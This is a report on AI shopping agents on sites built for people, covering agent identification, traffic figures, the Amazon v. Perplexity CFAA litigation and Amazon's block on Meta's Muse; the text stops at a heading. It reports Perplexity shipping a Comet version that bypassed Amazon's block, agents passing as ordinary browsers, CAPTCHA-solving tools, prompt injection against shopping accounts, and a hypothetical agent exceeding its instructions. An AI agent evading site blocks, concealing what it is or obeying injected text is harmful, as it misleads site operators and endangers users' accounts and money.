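# AI agents on freelance and retail sites built for people: identification, accountability and terms of service

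## How AI agents come to act on sites built for people

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, choosing its own actions. Companies now sell agents to the public, and customers use them on ordinary websites to shop, book travel, manage accounts and fill in forms. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The agent's developer is the company that makes it and usually runs the model behind it. Many of these sites are platforms, which connect buyers with sellers, or clients with workers, under their own rules.

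Those rules and the technology under them assume that the visitor is human. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) describes this visitor as one person who browses at human speed, reads for personal use and is socially and legally accountable for their actions. An agent can differ in all these ways and still be signed in as a regular customer.

### One order, from request to delivery

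Suppose a woman asks an agent's app for an electric kettle that costs no more than $40 and can be delivered by Friday. The app passes her request to the language model, together with standing instructions from the developer and a list of tools, such as opening a page, clicking and typing. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to recognise browsing agents, describes the loop that follows. At each step, the model receives the current state of the browser and outputs a tool call. The agent's software executes the call, and the resulting page becomes the input to the next step. In one step the agent types "kettle" into the search box, and in another it sorts the results by price. Once a kettle is in the basket, the agent signs in to her account, confirms her address, selects her saved card and presses the order button.

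An agent can exceed a $40 budget without knowing it, because a $36 kettle may come to $43 with delivery and tax, and many shops show that total only at the end. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) assessed 330 online stores with software that openly declared itself. The software could establish the full total at only 18 of them, though at most of the stores it collected too little evidence for a ranking. An agent that can't establish the total has to go on into the checkout, guess, or ask the user. For Fullstory's *A Tale of Three Agents*, a tester at the analytics company gave three consumer agents the same errands. Meta's Muse tended to fill in gaps in a request and confirm afterwards, while Instinct, which users reach by text message, tended to stop and ask. One person's trial of some twenty tasks is thin evidence, but it shows that the choice of product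 can determine whether the principal hears about the extra $3 before or after paying it.

After the agent clicks the order button, the order is handled like any other. The shop charges the woman's card, a warehouse packs the kettle and a courier delivers it. The shop's records show her name, address and card, just as they would if she had placed the order herself.

### What a site knows about its visitors

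An account ties activity on a site to a person through a payment card, an address and a history of orders or reviews. To open one, the user accepts the terms of service, which are the contract for using the site. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) lists the clauses that now affect agents, which are the bans on bots, automated access and sharing login details.

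Robots.txt, in use since 1994, is a file in which a site's operator asks automated visitors to keep away from some or all of its pages. The file cannot enforce this request, although Pattison and colleagues judge that most scrapers (programs that copy pages in bulk) still follow it. Its rules address visitors by name, and Search Engine Journal's *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees* points out that an agent such as Muse gives no name for them to match.

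Sites get an agent's name from the user-agent string, the line of text in which a browser or program identifies itself. The sender can write anything in it. When DataDome (2026), a seller of bot detection, sent a false ChatGPT-style string to roughly 700,000 sites, 79.7% let the visit through. Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (2026) reports 414,210 visits to one online marketplace in a single October week, all by attackers using the name of a popular consumer agent to try stolen passwords on the sign-in page. Real agents often leave their names out. Of the three agents in Fullstory's trial, only Anthropic's Claude Duet gave its name. A cryptographic signature on each request is much harder to fake, but only some agents attach one.

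A CAPTCHA is a puzzle designed so that people can solve it but programs cannot. CAPTCHA-solving tools now circulate among people who want to get their agents past these puzzles.

### Three routes to the same shop

A browser agent uses a website's pages by reading the screen or the page code, clicking and typing. It can run on the developer's servers or on the principal's computer, where it is either a browser extension or part of a browser made for agents, such as Perplexity's Comet. An agent can instead use a connector, an official interface through which a platform lets it act in a user's account with permissions the user can withdraw.

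| | Browser agent on the user's machine | Browser agent on the developer's servers | Official connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose machine contacts the site | The principal's | The developer's, or one it rents from a cloud company | Usually the developer's, through an interface the platform provides |
| Whose login the agent uses | The principal's, often already open in the browser | The principal's, once he or she has signed in or handed over the details | The principal's account, under a permission he or she grants |
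| What the site can see | What looks like the customer's usual browser | A browser connecting from a data centre, sometimes with a name or signature | Which agent is calling, for which account, and what it asks to do |
| Who can stop the agent | The principal or the developer; the site, if it recognises the agent | The principal or the developer; the site, if it recognises the agent | The principal, the developer or the platform, at any time |

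Agents that run locally, on the user's own device, leave the least trace. Pattison and colleagues describe agents that control a browser where the user is already signed in, or that use the user's cookies, the small files that let a site remember a login. The requests come from the user's device, and in the set-up that de Valois-Franklin and colleagues use to represent this kind of agent, the browser sends its ordinary user-agent string.

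An agent on the developer's servers is easier to notice because its requests come from a data centre. Muse, which Meta launched on 8 September 2026, works in a browser inside a virtual machine, a computer simulated in a data centre. According to Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026), 99.3% of requests in a sample of Muse's traffic came from cloud and content-delivery networks. The browser itself may still look normal. Meta tells users that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity" to the sites it visits. Help Net Security also describes a large telecom carrier whose site began receiving a new stream of automated visits the day after an unnamed consumer platform launched a personal agent. The visitors signed in, passed multi-factor authentication, reviewed bills and put devices in carts, while presenting as an ordinary desktop browser.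 The speed of their switch to a new browser version gave them away. Its share of their traffic went from almost none to about 98% in some 48 hours, while the carrier's human customers took about two weeks to move to it.

An agent that uses a connector reaches the platform through a separate channel, so the platform doesn't need to detect it. Developers can build connectors on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from Anthropic for linking agents to outside tools and data. The freelance platform Upwork offers a connector for work done in a user's account. In retail, commerce protocols standardise the checkout between an agent and a shop. Official routes like these also let platforms offer controls that a web page lacks. Walmart, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026), lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200. However, agents can use these routes only where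 a merchant or platform has adopted them.

### Why agents shop where people shop

Few merchants have adopted checkout technology made for AI agents. OpenAI announced Instant Checkout, which lets people buy inside ChatGPT, in September 2025. Marketing Brew's *Shopify is pushing forward with agents and AI* (2026) reports that by March 2026 only "about a dozen" of Shopify's millions of merchants were using such technology. OpenAI then scaled the plan back. Use of agent protocols had grown by the week of 23 November 2026, when Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) put their share at 20% of the agent orders on the fraud-prevention company's network. The other 80% presumably went through checkouts designed for people.

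A marketplace made only for agents would face a worse version of the same difficulty. The general shop that stocks the woman's kettle already has her card details and other buyers' reviews of the seller. A new site for bots would open with no customers, no payment arrangements and no reputations. The agent-only markets in the research literature are mostly simulations, such as Magentic Marketplace, which researchers use to study how agents trade with one another. Payment systems made for agents are in real use, but they carry tiny sums. Coin-Turk's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı* cites a count of 68.3 million agent payments on blockchains in the third quarter of 2026, worth a total of $3.7 million, or about five cents each on average.

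An agent-only site is clearly easier to oversee than a general one. Its operator can require registration, keep each principal's details on file and log every offer and message, because every participant is an agent and is expected to follow the site's procedure. When an agent uses a general site, the operator sees only a person's account and a stream of clicks.

### How much agent traffic there is

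HUMAN Security, a bot-protection company, recorded about eight times as many AI agent requests on its customers' sites and apps in October 2026 as in August, according to Search Engine Journal. Muse sent 59% of the October requests and OpenAI's agents sent about 30%. Product and search pages received 85% of the requests, while checkout and payment pages received 1.9%.

HUMAN's figures cover only its own customers' sites, and the company sells the service that identifies agents. A request is a single action, such as loading a page, so an agent that compares ten kettles and buys one produces many requests but one order. Even a request that reaches a checkout page may not lead to an order. The count also omits agents that HUMAN's methods fail to recognise, and those running on users' own machines are the most likely to be missed.

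Larger published figures usually measure something other than agent traffic alone. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) puts non-human traffic at more than half of the Internet's total, but that includes every kind of bot. Help Net Security reports that browser agents made 58.2 million requests on DataDome's network in September 2026, compared with nearly 25 billion from AI systems of all kinds over the quarter. Half of the 25 billion came from two Meta crawlers, which collect pages and don't make purchases. Growth rates also mislead. HUMAN Security's widely repeated figure of 7,851% growth in agent traffic during 2025 reflects growth from almost nothing, and the company's *The CISO's Guide to AI and Agentic Traffic* (2026) attributes only about 1.7% of that year's AI traffic to agents.

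AI agents also appear on some sites more than others. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) reports four months of unsolicited visits to its research sites, from January to May 2026. The visitors included scrapers, search crawlers and security scanners, but none clearly matched any of the browser agents under study. These visits predate Muse, and the research sites had nothing to sell. By contrast, the fraud-prevention company Accertify found that around Black Friday 2026 agents placed orders at 55% of the retailers it examined, though they made well under 1% of all purchases, according to Coin-Turk.

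Agents' behaviour on their visits is changing faster than those purchase figures suggest. The security company Cequence found that established agents took some action on 13% of their visits in November, up from 1.4% in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bots Hide Behind AI Agent Names to Hunt for Secrets*. This does not contradict HUMAN's 1.9%. Cequence includes signing in and managing an account as well as buying, and it counts visits, while HUMAN counts requests.

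### Three questions

Whichever route an agent takes, a site built for people often can't tell with any certainty that an agent is acting. *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Arkose Labs, another security vendor, found no verified identity in 97.7% of the legitimate agent sessions it observed between July and September 2026. Arkose evidently recognised those sessions as agents by other signs, so undeclared agents can sometimes be detected. A shop without such a service may have only the account to go by.

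When an AI agent makes a mistake on a shopping site, it can be unclear who is responsible. If the agent misreads a price and pays $55 for a kettle, or orders ten kettles by mistake, the shop's records list the buyer as a customer who never saw the checkout page. But the developer wrote the software that made the mistake, and the shop published the page. Evidence is also scarce. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues note that the only record of the terms displayed when the agent made its decision may be the agent's own.

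It can be unclear whom a shop's terms of service bind when an agent does the buying, because the customer accepted them but the agent's developer may have accepted nothing. Pattison and colleagues argue that people who may use a service should ordinarily be free to use it through an agent they have authorised, since the agent only exercises an entitlement they already hold. They think a site should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms, and by the least restrictive means. Their argument is strong where a shop can recognise an authorised agent, but weaker where it cannot tell a customer's agent from a thief's. HUMAN Security, for example, has documented an agent that added 11 cards and attempted 6 payments over two sessions, then turned to redeeming loyalty points. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity concerns whether the customer's permission is enough without the shop's.

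## Amazon v. Perplexity: who is using the site when an agent shops

Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. A customer can tell the Assistant to buy a kettle on Amazon, and it will do so in the customer's own account. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of those accounts, and sued in November 2025 when Perplexity refused. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the 1986 US anti-hacking law, which punishes people who access a computer without authorisation.

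Most of the argument so far has been about who accesses Amazon's site when an agent shops. In August 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, held that it was probably the customer. *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, describes this as the first federal appeals court ruling on how the CFAA applies to AI agents.

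### Amazon's objections to the Assistant

In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), traces the dispute to November 2024, when Perplexity's Buy with Pro feature placed customers' orders through a small number of Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Customers could have trouble returning items because the orders belonged to Perplexity's accounts. Kaba writes that Perplexity agreed to stop this practice and to keep its agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies had settled terms.

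Comet works in the customer's own account instead. Amazon noticed the Assistant in early August 2025 and asked Perplexity to make it identify itself. Perplexity refused, so Amazon put up a technical block. According to Kaba, Perplexity released a new version of Comet within 24 hours that bypassed the block. Further talks in September changed nothing, and Kaba's letter of 31 October gave Perplexity three days to comply.

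Amazon wanted the Assistant to identify itself in the user-agent string. Comet sent the same string as Google Chrome, according to the complaint as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and also confine them to the public parts of the site, as the law firm Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains. An agent that followed both rules could therefore look at products but could not sign in to buy them. Amazon also said that it could use such identification to block the Assistant, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026).

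Some of Amazon's objections are about how well the Assistant shops. Kaba writes that it may miss the best price or delivery option and doesn't offer to add a product to an existing delivery. This seems to be the customer's problem more than Amazon's, since a customer who gets a poor deal can stop using the Assistant.

The security objection is more serious. Kaba cites press reports that Comet was vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message and the agent follows them as though they came from its user. If the agent has access to a shopping account and a saved card, the attacker could exploit that access to steal from the user. Amazon also complained about the cost of tracing and blocking the Assistant, and argued that agents distort its advertising business, according to ABC Color's *Un juez prohíbe temporalmente a la IA de Perplexity realizar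 compras* (2026).

Perplexity accused Amazon of "bullying" in a blog post quoted by Insurance Journal (2025). It later told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon has a commercial interest in the outcome. ABC Color notes that Amazon blocks outside agents such as ChatGPT while its own agent, Rufus, works inside the store. Amazon may have both a selfish motive and a sound security concern, but neither decides whether Perplexity broke the CFAA.

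### The injunction of March 2026

In its complaint Amazon called Perplexity an intruder whose trespass "involves code rather than a lockpick", a phrase that Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act* (2025) quotes. To succeed under the CFAA, Amazon has to prove every item on a list that Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) sets out. Perplexity must have:

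- intentionally accessed a computer
- done so without authorisation, or gone beyond the authorisation it had
- obtained information by doing so
- obtained it from a "protected computer", which in practice means almost any computer on the Internet
- caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

Amazon also sued under California's counterpart to the CFAA, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). It asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would keep the Assistant out during the case. A court grants one only if the claimant will probably win and would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair, and if the balance of hardship and the public interest both favor the order.

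Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted the injunction on 9 March 2026. She found strong evidence that Perplexity used Comet to enter password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. She also found that information from those accounts went to Perplexity's servers, according to Courthouse News' *Perplexity AI asks Ninth Circuit to allow shopping tool on Amazon*. Amazon had documented more than $5,000 in costs and many hours of staff time spent on tools to block Comet. Her order barred Perplexity from the accounts and, as Search Engine Journal reported, required it to destroy the Amazon data it had collected through Comet.

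She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered a person's social media accounts in one place. Facebook users let it into their accounts, and it used that access to send promotional messages to their friends. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked the company's IP address, the number that identifies a computer on the Internet. Power Ventures switched to other addresses and continued to access Facebook.

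The Ninth Circuit held that Power Ventures had no authorisation after the letter, whatever the users wanted. The court compared Power Ventures to a man who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank. Once the bank has thrown him out and banned him, the friend's permission doesn't entitle him to return.

Like Power Ventures, Perplexity had its customers' permission, received a letter telling it to stop, and got Comet past a technical block. Chesney had to follow the Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Power Ventures* that a customer's consent could not override the site's refusal. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* describes her order as the first to extend that ruling to AI agents. According to Wilson Sonsini, she thought the question was close.

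Critics were much harsher. The lawyer Kieran McCarthy had called Chesney's decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to agents. He repeats that judgement in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), a post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, where he faults the order for ignoring that the Assistant acts on a user's instructions. That seems a fair criticism of a gap in the order, though not of its reading of *Power Ventures*. Chesney explained whose permission counted, but she assumed that Perplexity was the one accessing the site.

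Perplexity asked the judge to make Amazon post a $1 billion bond to cover Perplexity's losses if the injunction proved wrong. She refused, and also declined to suspend the order during an appeal, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*. Perplexity appealed the next day. The Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction before it could take effect on 17 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). As a result, no court order ever barred the Assistant from the store.

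### How the Assistant reaches Amazon

The appeal came down largely to a description of how Comet works. Suppose again that a customer asks for a kettle. The process that Wilson Sonsini draws from the court's opinion goes roughly like this:

1. Comet, running on the customer's computer, requests a page from Amazon's servers.
2. Amazon's servers send the page to the customer's computer, and Comet displays it.
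3. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers, together with the customer's request.
4. Perplexity's servers reply with an instruction, such as to click on a particular kettle.
5. The Assistant clicks, Comet requests the next page from Amazon, and the process repeats.

Perplexity's servers exchange messages with the customer's computer, which exchanges messages with Amazon's servers. The two companies' servers never contact each other directly.

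Perplexity argued that it could not have accessed Amazon's computers because none of its own computers had ever entered them. Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* reports that Perplexity compared the Assistant to autofill, the browser feature that enters a customer's address or card number in a form. Amazon answered that autofill doesn't control where the browser goes next. Perplexity's servers sent the Assistant instructions for moving through the store, so Amazon considered the Assistant's actions to be Perplexity's.

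Amazon had the stronger argument in that exchange, because autofill enters details that the customer has saved, while the Assistant chooses among products and pages. But Perplexity only needed the court to see the customer as the one using the tool, however capable the tool was, and the comparison didn't have to be exact for that.

At the hearing in June, the judges were unsure which comparison to adopt. According to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the customer might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. On that view, the case would closely resemble the safe-deposit box example. Judge John Hinderaker said that Congress did not have AI in mind when it passed the law in 1986, and asked whether an agent ever has intent.

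### The opinion of 4 August

The three judges ruled for Perplexity. Judge Milan Smith, who wrote the opinion, concluded from the five steps above that Perplexity itself did not communicate with Amazon's servers. He then considered whether Perplexity used the Assistant as a tool to get in, and concluded that the customer accesses Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help. Receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not, by themselves, amount to entering Amazon's servers.

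The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. The court read "whoever" to mean a person, which excludes the Assistant because it is a tool, "however advanced". The definition the court cited, from the federal chapter on firearms, covers companies as well as individuals. Perplexity could therefore break the CFAA, but the court would have to find that Perplexity itself had entered Amazon's computers or had used the Assistant to do so.

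Calling the Assistant a tool does not settle who is using it, because both the customer and Perplexity help determine what it does. The customer chooses the shop, sets the task and owns both the computer and the Amazon account. Perplexity's model chooses the individual clicks. The court gave more weight to the customer's part, which was easier to do because the requests came from the customer's machine. Educated Guesswork, a technical blog, explains that an agentic browser usually runs on the user's device while the model runs on its provider's servers. The court's reasoning should therefore apply to many other local agents.

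The court supported its reading with the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The rule matters in this civil dispute because the same words of the CFAA apply to lawsuits and prosecutions. The judges worried that if Perplexity was an intruder, the customers who let it in might also be criminals for helping it. They doubted that Congress had meant to expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution or to extend an anti-hacking law that far.

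Amazon's claim under California's CDAFA failed for the same reason, though the reasoning fits that statute less well. SCC Online reports that the CDAFA defines access to include "causing input to" a computer. Perplexity's servers determine each click, which causes input to Amazon's computers, so Perplexity is arguably one of the causes of that input. The court acknowledged that the definition may be broader, but said the inquiry still centres on the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and held that this person was the customer.

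The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. It reasoned that customers who had a worse experience shopping through the Assistant would blame the Assistant, since they had chosen to use it, and that Amazon had offered only limited evidence of cyber-risk. The judges wrote that an injunction would "impair consumer choice" and hold back a new technology. They vacated Chesney's order and sent the case back to her.

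### Where the ruling leaves the customer

If the customer is the one accessing Amazon, Amazon might have a claim against the customer, a question Goldman raises in comments included in McCarthy's post. The court used the rule of lenity partly to protect shoppers from criminal liability, but its answer treats the shopper as the one accessing the site, which is how Amazon wanted it to treat Perplexity.

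The Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) gives shoppers a good defence. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was entitled to use, but not for that purpose. The Court held that he had not violated the CFAA. It described the question as whether the gates are up or down. A person either may enter a part of a computer system or may not, and a bad reason for entering doesn't turn permitted entry into a crime. Someone who signs in to her own Amazon account is entering a part of the system that Amazon has opened to her. Her position would be weaker if Amazon had suspended the account. The Court left open whether a contract can prohibit entry without any technical barrier.

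The Ninth Circuit also followed *Van Buren* in defining access as entering a computer system or a particular part of it, such as a file or folder. The emphasis on entry helped Perplexity, because someone who receives a picture of a page learns what is on it without entering the computer that sent it.

Amazon can also act against shoppers under contract law. In a footnote, the court said its ruling does not stop Amazon from regulating access through the terms of service that its users accept. Amazon can therefore forbid customers to shop through outside agents and close the accounts of those who do. It could also sue them, but that would be unattractive because the damages for a single purchase would be tiny and the defendant would be a paying customer.

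*hiQ v. LinkedIn* shows how much a contract can matter after a CFAA claim fails. hiQ Labs copied public LinkedIn profiles in bulk and sold employers predictions about their staff. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit concluded that collecting data from public pages was probably not access "without authorisation" and left in place an order that stopped LinkedIn from blocking hiQ.

hiQ lost in the end. Later in 2022 the district court found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, both by copying profiles and through contractors who used fake accounts. hiQ then agreed to a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping the site.

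hiQ's success in the appeals court gives an agent's developer only limited help. That decision concerned public pages, so it would cover an agent comparing kettles but not one paying for them inside an account. The developer may have a better defense to a contract claim than hiQ did, because hiQ had accepted LinkedIn's agreement itself, while a developer whose customers do all the signing in may never have accepted Amazon's.

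### How far *Power Ventures* still reaches

The Ninth Circuit distinguished *Power Ventures* rather than overruling it, saying that most of that decision was about authorisation, while the dispute over the Assistant was about access. The facts support this distinction better than the court's brief explanation does. Power Ventures connected to Facebook from its own computers, so Facebook could try to stop it by blocking an IP address. The Assistant's requests to Amazon came from customers' homes and offices, so a similar block would not have kept it out.

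*Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 district court decision, involved technology closer to Comet's. BrandTotal, an advertising analytics company, offered a browser extension called UpVoice that collected information about the ads its users saw. The district court found that the 2021 version read only data that Meta had already sent to the user and did not communicate with Meta's servers. The Ninth Circuit conceded that the Assistant, which fills a basket and places an order, seems to do more than collect data passively. Perplexity's case therefore fell between the two cases, and the court acknowledged that neither was an exact match.

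Several civil liberties groups wanted the court to consider more than shopping. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, filed *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) in support of Perplexity, with Mozilla, the research group EleutherAI and others. The brief's argument was close to the one the court adopted. After the ruling, EFF said that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool.

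The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, were more concerned about journalists and researchers. They warned in a joint brief (ACLU, 2026) that a broad reading of the CFAA would discourage reporting and research in the public interest. According to the institute's summary, researchers often study a platform with the help of volunteers who give a browser extension or other tool access to their accounts. If a cease-and-desist letter could make that access illegal under the CFAA, the platform could decide who was allowed to study it.

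That danger is real, and platforms have an obvious motive to use such a power. But many research tools only record what a site shows their users, as UpVoice did, and the court could have protected those tools without ruling on one that spends money. The brief gives a strong reason to read the CFAA narrowly, but a weaker one to conclude that the Assistant doesn't violate it.

MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to uphold 'narrow injunction' against Perplexity* (2026) summarises the brief in which Amazon argued that the injunction was narrow, covering only password-protected parts of the site, and that courts had stopped similar intrusions for as long as trespass laws had existed. The comparison with trespass is persuasive about Amazon's right to set rules for its own property, but it doesn't help with the question on which Amazon lost, because a trespass claim also depends on who entered.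 Trade groups for retailers, news publishers and airlines also filed briefs in the appeal.

### Agents that run on the developer's servers

The court limited its holding to the CFAA's concept of access and to the Assistant as described in the evidence. Its first question was whether the developer communicates directly with the shop's servers. For an agent such as Muse, the answer would be yes, because a computer that Meta owns or rents requests the shop's pages.

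Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents use. A developer that ignored this advice would be in much the same position as Power Ventures. Once the shop sent the developer a letter telling it to stop, the customer's permission might no longer be enough to authorize its access.

The developer could still argue that a customer who sends an agent to a shop is the one visiting it, wherever the browser is running. Goldman recalls a copyright case about Cablevision, a cable company that let subscribers record programmes on machines it kept on its own premises. The court held that the subscribers made the copies, because they pressed the button. A judge could apply the same reasoning to a shopping agent. But Cablevision's machines recorded the programme the subscriber had picked, whereas an agent may make dozens of choices itself.

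Goldman also discusses a case that points the other way, Ticketmaster's 2007 win against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets in bulk. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers operated the software, but RMG kept helping them, for instance by passing their requests through many IP addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. He expects courts to look closely at how much a developer does for its users and, past some undefined point, to treat the developer as the legally relevant actor. Perplexity's quick release of a version that evaded Amazon's block might count as help of this kind, although the Ninth Circuit did not treat it as access.

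Buy with Pro would probably have failed the test. Perplexity placed the orders through accounts it managed, so it would have been hard to say that the customer was using Amazon's site.

If the legal line depends on whose computer connects to the shop, developers who follow Wilson Sonsini's advice will tend to run agents on the customer's laptop, where shops find them hardest to detect. The customer may see no difference between an agent on her laptop and one in a data centre.

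### Agents that go beyond their instructions

Perplexity argued that any intent to enter a password-protected page belonged to the customer, because the Assistant acted only at the customer's direction. The argument is strong when the customer asks for a kettle and the Assistant buys one, but weak if she asks it only to compare prices and it opens her order history and changes her saved address.

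The CFAA requires intentional access by a person. The customer did not intend the extra steps. The Assistant is a tool and, on the court's reading, can't be the one who accesses the account. Perplexity's servers sent the instructions, but nobody at Perplexity chose them or knew about them. Quite possibly, no one would have violated the CFAA, even though something had gone wrong in a private account. The customer's permission to use those pages would make a violation even harder to establish.

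An attack would be easier to classify. If someone hid instructions in a product page and the Assistant followed them by sending out the customer's address, the attacker would have meant to get into the account. He would be a natural defendant under the CFAA, whether or not anyone could find him.

Other areas of law seem better suited to ordinary errors. The Ninth Circuit expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. A customer whose agent buys the wrong thing would care about who has to pay for it, which a ruling about access doesn't decide.

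### The case since August

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The August opinion therefore remains precedent in the Ninth Circuit.

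Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, the day after it began blocking Muse. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon now relies more on contract law than on hacking law, and that it accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that was contradicted by Perplexity's own servers. If the statement in question is that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, Amazon is disputing the fact on which the August ruling depends. The judges ruled on the evidence they had at the time, and a trial could produce a different description of how the Assistant works.

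At a hearing on 20 November, Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss the amended complaint. According to *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026), the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the activities of Perplexity's employees, might be viable. Such a claim could avoid the difficulty Amazon faced in August. An employee who signs in to Amazon to test the Assistant is using the site on Perplexity's behalf. The employee may also have accepted Amazon's terms, which could give Amazon the contractual link to Perplexity that it lacks when only customers sign in.

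The court has since dismissed part of the suit but allowed Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 1 December 2026). Those claims may have survived because the Assistant works differently on these devices, perhaps with Perplexity's servers contacting Amazon themselves. That would fit Amazon's accusation about the servers, but it is an inference. Surviving a motion to dismiss allows Amazon to try to prove its claims but gives little indication of whether it will succeed.

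Chesney set the trial for 27 September 2027, and the two companies expected it to last five to seven days (Miller, 2026, *Amazon-Perplexity AI dispute over AI shopping agents gets trial date*). She chose the date in May 2026, before the Ninth Circuit's ruling and Amazon's new complaint. In the meantime, Amazon remains free to enforce its terms against its own customers and to block any agent it can recognise.

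## Shops that refuse outside agents: Amazon's block on Meta's Muse and eBay's terms

Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of Sunday 20 September 2026, twelve days after Meta launched it. Customers who had sent Muse to the store saw a popup that read, "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use" (quoted in Constantin). The popup added that customers had agreed to those conditions. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon had earlier asked Meta to remove the store from Muse entirely, but Meta declined.

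Muse already had a large following. It reached the top of Apple's chart of free apps in the US within about a week, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*. In October Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set it up. According to Mint, he also claimed that over a quarter of users had shopped with it and that the average purchase exceeded $200. These are Meta's own figures, and they aren't enough to calculate total sales. Reuters' *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026) says the quarter refers to weekly active users, presumably a smaller group than the 10 million. Only 8% of US shoppers use agents to buy things, according to a Salesforce report cited by Reuters.

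Amazon's block on Muse extended an existing policy. PPC Land's *Amazon's new AI agent rules shake up sellers before March 4 deadline* (2026) cites research from September 2025 that singled out Amazon among large American and British retailers for blocking AI bots. Muse was probably easier for Amazon to recognise because its traffic came from data centres.

### Amazon's complaints and Meta's answer

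Amazon complained that Meta never told it Muse would access its store, that Muse doesn't identify itself there, that it appears to capture and store customers' login details, and that it scrapes data from their accounts. The complaint about identification looks well founded, since Meta tells users that Muse's browsing will appear as their own activity.

At the launch, Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promised that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods". Passwords go into secure storage on the virtual machine where Muse runs, and Muse can use them without seeing them. This includes passwords the user types into Muse's browser.

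Meta's answer therefore confirms that it stores the passwords, which is what Amazon complained about. The design reduces one risk, because an attacker can't trick a language model into repeating a password it was never given. However, an attacker could still trick it into misusing an account that is already open. To guard against that, a separate agent called Sentinel must approve everything Muse sends to the Internet, and Muse asks the user before it buys anything. It is hard to judge from Meta's own description how well these safeguards work. Meta also plans a version of the virtual machine encrypted with a key that only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it", which implies that Meta could, at least in principle, access the data in the current version.

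"Scraping" is a loaded word for some of what Muse does with account data, since it has to read a customer's order history to reorder the coffee she bought in June. What happens to that history afterwards matters more. Meta promises not to share data from the virtual machine with its advertising systems. It also lets users opt out of having their interactions train its models, so training is evidently the default. It is unclear from the announcement whether those interactions include pages from a shopping account. When Reuters asked about Amazon's specific claims in November, Meta declined to comment.

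### The clauses

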